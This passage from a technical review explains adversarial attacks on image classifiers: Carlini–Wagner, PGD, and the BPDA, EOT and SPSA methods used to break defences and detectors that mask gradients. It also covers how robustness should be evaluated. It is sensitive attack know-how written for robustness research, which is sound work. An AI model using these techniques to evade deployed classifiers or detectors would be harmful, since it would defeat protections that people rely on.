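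Because f uses logits directly, it has a usable slope however saturated the probabilities are. Using logits also helps on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST examples, including two that applied the same formula, one to probabilities and the other to logits. With a randomly chosen target class, the probability version succeeded 44% of the time and the logit version 100%. A probability has a tiny slope near the original image and a much larger one near the boundary, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large later on. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% longer than those from the logit version.

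A change of variable keeps the pixel values valid:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The attack searches over w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 3 gives 0.998. Carlini and Wagner wanted to avoid clipping the pixel values after each step because clipping can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which they used. For the best f, however, clipping did just as well, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for the tanh method.

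The two-pixel image from the discussion of norms illustrates the effect of c. Its margin is 1, and the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.2. If the attacker accepts any wrong answer and sets c = 0.04, the penalised objective is lowest at a length of 0.1, where the classifier is still right. From c = 0.08 upwards, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. In a real network the loss is not linear, and a large c makes the first steps move quickly towards the target class, with little weight on keeping the perturbation small. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after each success and raising it after each failure.

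The perturbations can be so small that rounding the pixel values to whole numbers, as an image file requires, destroys them. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before counting it as a success. Where rounding weakened an attack, they could repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions for two other norms. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding pixels that contribute little, until the attack fails with the pixels that remain. The ℓ∞ attack replaces the distance term with a penalty on every change above a threshold, then lowers the threshold. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the search alternates between two pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to the other grows.

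The attack takes a lot of computation. In the comparison of objectives, the search used 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target class. Covering all nine wrong classes would take 1.8 million, while FGSM needs only one. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sets a budget of 2,000 queries. Shorter runs are often enough, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Attacks took up to a few minutes per image, which is acceptable for a test but far too slow for adversarial training.

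### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100, following the original procedure. The earlier attacks all failed on these networks, but the new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the average perturbation size for a randomly chosen target class, with ℓ0 counted in pixels.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
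|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%. Part of that rise could come from a less successful search, since each figure is only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. Even so, the network was still very easy to fool, because an ℓ2 distance of 0.60 spread over an image's 3,072 values is a typical change of less than 3/255 per value.

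A second experiment varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance between the original images and the adversarial examples found by the new ℓ2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples further away.

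Carlini and Wagner then fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that it misclassified them by a wide margin. Nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, but reaching 100% transfer to a distilled network took κ = 40.

### Testing a defence with a strong attack

Carlini and Wagner concluded from the case that designers of a defence should attack it directly with a powerful method and show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it. The transfer test can expose a defence that only blocks gradients. In their first paper, they had also urged designers to find out why an attack fails, since the reason may be superficial. JSMA had no guarantee of optimality, so its failure was weak evidence of robustness.

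Papernot and colleagues, who had introduced the defence, conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a variant to address its failures. Dong and colleagues later cited the episode as an example of the arms race between attacks and defences that Papernot and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

The L-BFGS attack from 2013 had a good enough optimisation algorithm, but its objective did not suit a distilled network's very large logits. Carlini and Wagner report that the attack works on distilled networks once it uses their f, and that dividing the logits by T before computing cross-entropy also removes the problem. FGSM still failed after the same division, and they could not explain why.

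On ordinary networks, the new attack's improvement over older ones depended on the norm. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, its average ℓ2 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier minimum-norm attack. DeepFool's average was therefore at least five times the true minimum. Under ℓ∞, repeated small FGSM steps did slightly better than the new attack, with an average distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

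The same mismatch can still produce misleading results. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at various temperatures, without distillation, and attacked them at T = 1 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They reasoned that T = 1 would keep the attack's gradients at full strength, but defensively distilled networks saturate in this setting. The table gives accuracy under two attacks.

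| Training temperature | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19.19% |
| 100 | 94.29% | 37.32% |

For the network trained at T = 100, PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 57 points. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are not robust to attacks aimed at a chosen class. The Carlini–Wagner figures are also unreliable, because that attack left an ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy when PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

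## PGD and how it became the standard attack

By 2017 a tester could use FGSM, which needs one gradient per image but often misses adversarial examples, or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which can need 200,000. Projected gradient descent (PGD) falls between them in computation. It takes a series of small FGSM steps, often between 7 and 100, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called it the most popular white-box attack. Its reputation came partly from an argument that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

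### The algorithm

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ₀ by drawing each entry uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x + δ. Add α, the step size, to every entry of δ with a positive slope and subtract α from every entry with a negative one.
3. Project the result back onto the budget by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Then clip the pixel values to the valid range.
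4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point as often as computation allows, and count the image as misclassified if any run fools the classifier.

Apart from the pixel clipping, one round of stepping and projecting is

δ_{k+1} = clip(δ_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ_k, y)), −ε, ε)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for example, an entry at 7/255 with a positive slope moves to 9/255, and the projection returns it to 8/255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. (The attack climbs the loss, but this is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

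Most of this algorithm dates from a year earlier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and many did. One of their attacks was the new basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. It begins at the original image and changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step. Their rule of thumb for the number of steps gives 10 for a budget of 8/255, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget without taking too long to compute.

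They compared the iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network at the smallest budget, 2/255. Accuracy then fell little further until the budget passed 32/255, when the noise was starting to destroy the image. The iterative method used finer perturbations and fooled the network more often, but it stopped improving at about 48/255.

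A one-dimensional example shows what the extra steps achieve. Suppose an attacker can change an image in only one way, by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ²

The classifier is wrong where the margin m is negative, which is between δ = 0.28 and δ = 0.72. At δ = 0 the margin has a slope of −1, so the attack increases δ. FGSM takes one full step to δ = 1 and fails because the margin there is 0.2 again. With signed steps of 0.25, the attack first reaches δ = 0.25, where the margin is 0.0125, and then succeeds at δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05.

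A poor step size can still make the attack fail. A step of 0.8 overshoots to δ = 0.8, where the margin is 0.04 and its slope has changed sign, so the next step returns to 0 and the attack alternates between 0 and 0.8 forever. With steps of 0.01, the attack needs 28 steps to succeed, so a 20-step attack would fail. A random start can make up for a bad step size. For example, a step of 0.8 from δ = −0.3 lands on 0.5.

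### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added the random start and put the attack inside a larger problem. They defined a robust network as one whose weights, θ, solve

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Statisticians have studied min-max problems like this one since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The formulation also covers earlier work, since training on FGSM examples amounts to solving the inner problem with a linear approximation of the loss.

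This formulation is attractive because a good solution comes with a guarantee. If the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability and the answer is right. A network whose loss stays below 0.69 everywhere within the budget is therefore safe from every attack with that budget, including attacks not yet invented. But the guarantee requires finding the true maximum of the inner problem, and a neural network's loss can have many local maxima. Earlier researchers had considered the problem intractable, so they used linear approximations.

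Mądry and colleagues trained their networks by running PGD on each batch of images and updating the weights with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem shows that this update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

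For MNIST, Madry et al. used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, and for CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. They saw no benefit in restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start each time it is reused. Network size mattered a good deal. Very small networks trained on PGD examples ended up predicting the same class for every image, though the same networks could learn to classify unaltered images accurately.

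### The case for a universal attack

To find out how hard the inner problem is in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

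The runs ended at different points, depending on their random starts. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line from one to another. So the loss had many separate maxima of nearly equal height, much as training a network from different starting weights tends to give similar final losses. Because PGD finds only one of these maxima per run, we can learn little from a single run about what adversarial perturbations are like. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack based on that gradient alone could not find them.

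From this they inferred that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, where a first-order attack is one that uses only gradients. They reasoned that if 100,000 runs found nothing better, other gradient-based attacks probably wouldn't either, so a network that resists PGD should resist them all. They compared this to cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They presented the claim as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist.

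### What the clustering leaves open

Finding no outlier in 100,000 runs means that probably fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to a much higher loss. But in high dimensions, even a wide region can take up a far smaller share of the volume than that. A region that spans half of the allowed range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image takes up about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the volume of allowed perturbations. Random starts would practically never land in it, and PGD would find it only if the gradients outside it happened to lead there.

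PGD can miss adversarial examples on very simple classifiers, even with random restarts. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input value. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The success rate fell to 92.39% when the attack could reach only one of the two wrong classes, and the researchers note that good classifiers typically have few reachable wrong classes.

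In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the many-restart experiment on an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that penalises differences between the logits of different images. They ran PGD 10,000 times per image. For some images, the final losses varied widely, and only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong answer. The clustering of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw therefore does not hold for all neural networks.

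Losses can also cluster because the attack has failed. The conjecture assumes that the gradient contains useful information, which isn't true of a defensively distilled network. If every slope rounds to zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. A hundred thousand runs would then produce losses tightly clustered around zero, even though the network has adversarial examples close by. Several later defences passed PGD tests because their gradients were misleading.

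### How PGD did on Mądry's own networks

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with the same attack they had trained on, a practice that had already produced misleading figures for FGSM training. But they also invited others to find stronger attacks, in *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). They published the code and architecture of two adversarially trained networks but kept the weights secret for several months, so outsiders could only build attacks on other networks and hope they transferred. Then they released the weights and started a ranking of white-box attacks, with FGSM and PGD as the first entries.

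The table combines entries from the two rankings with results from Gowal and colleagues, who tuned PGD's settings and gave it far more computation. The networks are 98.53% and 87.14% accurate on unaltered images.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| | tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 1,800 restarts | 88.21% |
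| | best submission (August 2021) | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| | tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 44.51% |
| | PGD combined with runs aimed at each wrong class, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts per class | 44.03% |

On MNIST, nearly four years of submissions lowered the accuracy measured by PGD with 50 restarts by only 1.62 points. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy achieved by any attack is 1.18 points below the result from PGD with ten restarts and 3.01 points below the result from a single run. Croce and Hein measured 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10 with a set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. These figures are all upper bounds on the networks' true robust accuracy, and nobody has proved how far above it they are. But attacks that work in different ways produced almost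 the same CIFAR-10 figure, which suggests that better attacks would lower it only slightly. PGD's estimates were nearly right for these two networks, and adversarial training had given them real robustness.

The missing 1.62 points are also consistent with the clustering experiment. If PGD with restarts failed on about 1.6% of MNIST images, a random sample of five would include none of those images 92% of the time.

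The MNIST result conflicts with Mądry and colleagues' expectation that their networks would resist attackers without gradients even better than those with them. The expectation held for transfer attacks, the best of which left the MNIST network with 92.76% accuracy, but not for Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. In Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, lower than any of the three gradient-based attacks they ran. Tuned PGD lowered accuracy slightly further, but it needed up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack, because the useful gradients were hard to find from a random start.

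Gowal and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the two networks. They found that the CIFAR-10 network is almost linear close to each image, so the attack works from most starting points. The MNIST network is much less smooth, and the number of restarts matters more there than the choice of loss.

### Steps, step sizes and restarts

Accuracy under PGD means little without the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on their MNIST network with 40 steps and one run. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered this to 91.8%, keeping 40 steps but using 20 restarts gave 90.4%, and doing both gave 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% with seven steps, the number used in training, and 45.8% with 20.

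For some other networks, the attack's settings decide whether a defence appears to work at all. Mosbach and colleagues tested MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, first with the usual 40 small steps and then with 200 steps about 20 times as large. Logit squeezing, one of the defences in the table, penalises large logits.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
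|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training with PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |

The usual settings overstated accuracy by at least seven percentage points for the adversarially trained network and by more than 65 for the network trained with logit squeezing. How far accuracy falls under stronger settings is therefore informative, but a small drop is only weak evidence of robustness, because adding steps or restarts makes no difference on a network whose gradients have vanished.

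No single step size suits every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.93% with steps of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that constrains a network's hidden features, the same step sizes reduced accuracy to 17.04%, 13.79% and 4.39%. A step of 2ε can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so PGD becomes something like a random search guided by gradients, which helps when the gradients are poor but wastes steps when they are good.

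Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a poorly chosen step size. In runs of 1,000 steps, Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and even then the final results were no better. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, and designed a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

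Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the step size, the loss and the update rule on a single run, then spending the remaining computation on restarts. They found that the common choice, signed steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal for every model they had tested over a year. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, tuning lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network from 89.62% to 89.03%, but on the CIFAR-10 network, with 20 steps and ten restarts, tuning changed accuracy by only 0.03 points.

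Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the course of a PGD run reveals more than its final result. The experiment used one small network design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and recorded 20-step runs on 3,000 images per model. Two adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves under attacks at a budget of 0.1, although at 0.2 one kept 68.24% accuracy and the other only 8.35%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness. But the models' robust accuracies at 0.1 were also similar, at 75.26% and 72.98%, so similar curves are to be expected. The large gap at 0.2 mainly shows that a PGD result at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another.

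### Why researchers adopted it

The universality argument suggested that one attack might be enough. Researchers could check this through the public challenges, in which anyone who claimed to have a stronger attack could run it on the same 10,000 test images and compare the result with PGD's.

Adversarial training spread PGD further, because everyone who used it already had the attack in their code. Each batch takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training, because it needs seven attack steps as well as the weight update, but adversarial training was one of the few defences that later attacks did not break. Researchers have since improved on it. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists CIFAR-10 models from 2024 with robust accuracies of 68% to 70%, compared with 44% for Mądry's network. One of these models adds a filtering operation to an adversarially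 trained network.

PGD is also fast enough for routine testing. With twenty steps and ten restarts, it takes 200 gradient computations per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack can take a thousand times as many. A tester who fixes the norm, the perturbation budget and the number of steps gets a single number to compare with those in other papers.

Mosbach and colleagues observed that many papers claiming robustness relied mainly on PGD with its default settings, assuming this was a strong attack. Their own results showed that the same settings can be almost adequate for one network and useless for another.

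### Variants built to transfer

Many later modifications of PGD are designed to fool a network that the attacker cannot inspect. In these transfer attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and tries not to overfit it to that network. The momentum variant adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each new one, so that a single unusual gradient does not change the direction of the search. The input-diversity variant transforms the image at random before computing each gradient, and the translation-invariant variant looks for perturbations that work on shifted copies of the image. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested these three and eight other attacks for this setting on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. All but two fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on more than 40% of images, but none exceeded 4% on an adversarially trained one, where the translation-invariant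 variant reached 2.81%. White-box attacks are far more effective on such networks, and reduce the accuracy of another adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study to 34.96%. A tester who has access to the gradients but uses a transfer attack would therefore greatly overstate the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

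## Defences that passed PGD and failed under attacks built for them

After PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack became standard tests, researchers published defences that appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions in which each paper had claimed robustness.

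"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Networks trained on FGSM examples instead learn to mask their gradients. The table covers six of the seven defences with masked gradients, and the seventh, a detector, is discussed later.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
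|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | stochastic | tested with a single gradient step | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
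| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | vanishing | over 95% | 55% |

The input transformations and Defense-GAN were tested under ℓ2, and the rest used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The two defences that held up were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method with a claimed accuracy of only 16% at half the ℓ∞ budget.

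### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some part of the defence changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same until the pixel value crosses the next threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

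A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the classifier's output layer by layer, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of the layers together in reverse order. One layer with a slope of zero therefore makes the whole gradient zero. Athalye and colleagues avoid this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces that layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

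Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying it, and the margin is 5 × (0.65 − the rounded value). A value of 0.58 rounds to 0.6, so the margin is 0.25 and the classifier is right. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the slope is zero and PGD never changes the pixel. On the backward pass, BPDA treats rounding as if it left the value unchanged, which gives a slope of −5. The attack then raises the pixel in steps of 0.02. At 0.66 the value rounds to 0.7, the margin drops to −0.25 and the classifier is wrong.

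Many defences clean up the image before classifying it and return something close to the original, so an attacker can often get good enough gradients by assuming, on the backward pass, that the cleanup changes nothing. Athalye and colleagues did this against JPEG compression. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. Using the approximation on both passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

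Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one choice may be of little use for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over k random draws, t₁ to t_k, at every step of the attack:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · (∇ₓL(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(t_k(x), y))

Ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network. The random resizing defence enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it with zeros in a random position. Its designers had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible and tested only a fixed set of resizing patterns, to which their perturbations overfitted. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the network predict a class of their choice for every image, even though they counted an attack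 as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

The third problem arises when a defence runs a long computation before classifying the image. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability. Defense-GAN searches for the closest image that its generative model can produce. Each search amounts to a very deep network, and multiplying the slopes of that many layers can make the gradient vanish or explode.

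One way round this is to search only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's model can generate. By their figures, the average ℓ2 distance was only 1.46 times that for an undefended network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged and misclassify them. The real version searches imperfectly and changes them slightly, which often makes the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, so the 55% in the table is partly due to the defence's imperfect search.

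### Testing a different function from the one deployed

A model's loss under a particular attack can be lower than its loss under the worst perturbation in the budget. Uesato and colleagues call this gap the model's obscurity to that attack. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until it scores well against the attack may increase obscurity instead of robustness.

Their clearest example is the high-level guided denoiser, which won a 2017 competition for defences against attackers with no access to the model. It passes the image through a network that removes perturbations and then through an ordinary classifier. For the white-box test, its designers had computed perturbations on the classifier alone and applied them to the full system. In Uesato and colleagues' replication on ImageNet, the system kept 75% accuracy under this test with a perturbation budget of 2/255. But the denoiser is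 a smooth neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through both parts. When Uesato and colleagues did so with PGD, accuracy fell to 0%.

For defences without usable gradients, they adapted an older optimisation method called SPSA. It changes every pixel value up or down at random by a small amount, changes them all the opposite way, and compares the two losses. Averaging many such comparisons estimates the slope over a finite distance. In the rounding example, the margin is 0.25 at a pixel value of 0.63 and 0.75 at 0.53, so the estimated slope is −5, the same as with BPDA. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with a different method.

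SPSA exposed gradient masking in other defences but almost none in Mądry's. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The defences' developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

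One of the thirteen, by Verma and Swami, is based on error-correcting codes. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones. Separate classifiers each learn to output one digit, and the system predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the combined output. An attacker should therefore have to fool several classifiers at once. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

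Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because Verma and Swami's paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can make every image the same grey, so the attack must have been failing. Verma and Swami had concluded from the same curve that the attack was working, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

The cause was a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code, which made the gradients numerically unstable, much as very large logits did in defensive distillation. Each classifier ended in a sigmoid, which maps its score to the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy.

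Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. PGD then cut accuracy below 20%. Next they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes, ran it from five random starts per class, and counted it as successful if any of the 100 steps in a run fooled the system. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

Another of the thirteen, mixup inference, averages the classifier's logits over several blends of the input with other images. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that averaged the finished perturbations from several PGD runs, and reported roughly 57% accuracy. Averaging failed perturbations seldom produces a successful one. When Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradients for every PGD step through the blending, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without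 the defence.

Combining a masking defence with adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone, because masking causes the attack that generates the training perturbations to fail. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding had 30% accuracy under attack, against 47% for Mądry's network. The adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

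### Detectors that recognised the attack

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Their failures are relevant to how much researchers can learn about adversarial perturbations from an attack.

The detector among the nine ICLR papers computes local intrinsic dimensionality, a quantity based on the distances between an image and its neighbours inside the network. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had unusually high values. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, without taking the detector into account at all. It passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. (Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.)

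Uesato and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. A detector based on a generative model caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of natural images. They then added the model's probability estimate to the attack's objective. The detector caught none of the new examples, and the model assigned them higher probabilities than it assigned the original photographs.

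A third detector, by Roth and colleagues, adds noise to the image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for a normal image. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it caught standard attacks. PGD keeps increasing the loss after it has fooled the classifier, so the classifier labels its examples with abnormally high confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as close as possible to the decision boundary, where a little noise easily changes the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an attack that makes the image's logits, averaged over the noise, match those of an ordinary image from another class. Its examples all fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

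In all three cases, researchers had mistaken a pattern in the examples produced by particular attacks for a property of all adversarial examples. PGD's examples showed that the underlying classifiers were vulnerable, but they were not representative of the other adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

### Signs of a failed attack

Some symptoms of masking show up in ordinary test results. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, since the latter sees at most the classifier's outputs. If black-box attacks do better, the gradients are probably misleading. The thermometer encoding paper already contained this sign, because perturbations computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67% while its white-box attack left 80%. Athalye and colleagues list four others:

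- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful;
- with no limit on the perturbation, the attack still does not reach 100% success.

An attack should do better with many steps than with one, but past some point further steps should make no difference. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that the attack has converged. If accuracy keeps falling, the first run was too short, and if the attack never lowered accuracy at all, the gradient may be useless. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, since a black-box attack can be weaker on average and still succeed on many images where the gradient-based attack failed.

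Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such advice into measurements that a program can make during an attack.

| Failure | What the program checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | the gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | the loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
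| Faulty implementation | the final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one in the run did | keep the best image |
| No convergence | the last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the total fall in the attack's loss | more steps or larger ones |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | the example fools the simplified model used by the attack, but not the full defence | include the whole defence |
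| Attack stuck in a flat region | an attack with no budget limit fails | change the loss |

The third failure came from the attack code, not from any defence. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had succeeded. Anyone who relied on those libraries could have overstated a defence's robustness even if the defence did not mask gradients.

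A warning sign doesn't show how much of the measured robustness is false. Square Attack beat three gradient-based attacks on Mądry's MNIST network, which is a warning sign, but the network kept about 88% accuracy under every later attack. A defence that shows no warning signs may still fail. Black-box attacks work poorly against randomised defences, so comparing them with white-box attacks reveals little about those defences. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass it. Pintor and colleagues likewise say that a more powerful attack may still succeed when none of their indicators has triggered.

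### The same pattern in recent defences

Diffusion purification, a successor to PixelDefend, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods and a testing toolkit, reports that the defence's robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues (2025) attacked it properly, even when it took a majority vote over several purified copies. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion steps incorrectly and had sampled too little of the randomness, repeating the problems with vanishing and stochastic gradients seen in 2018.

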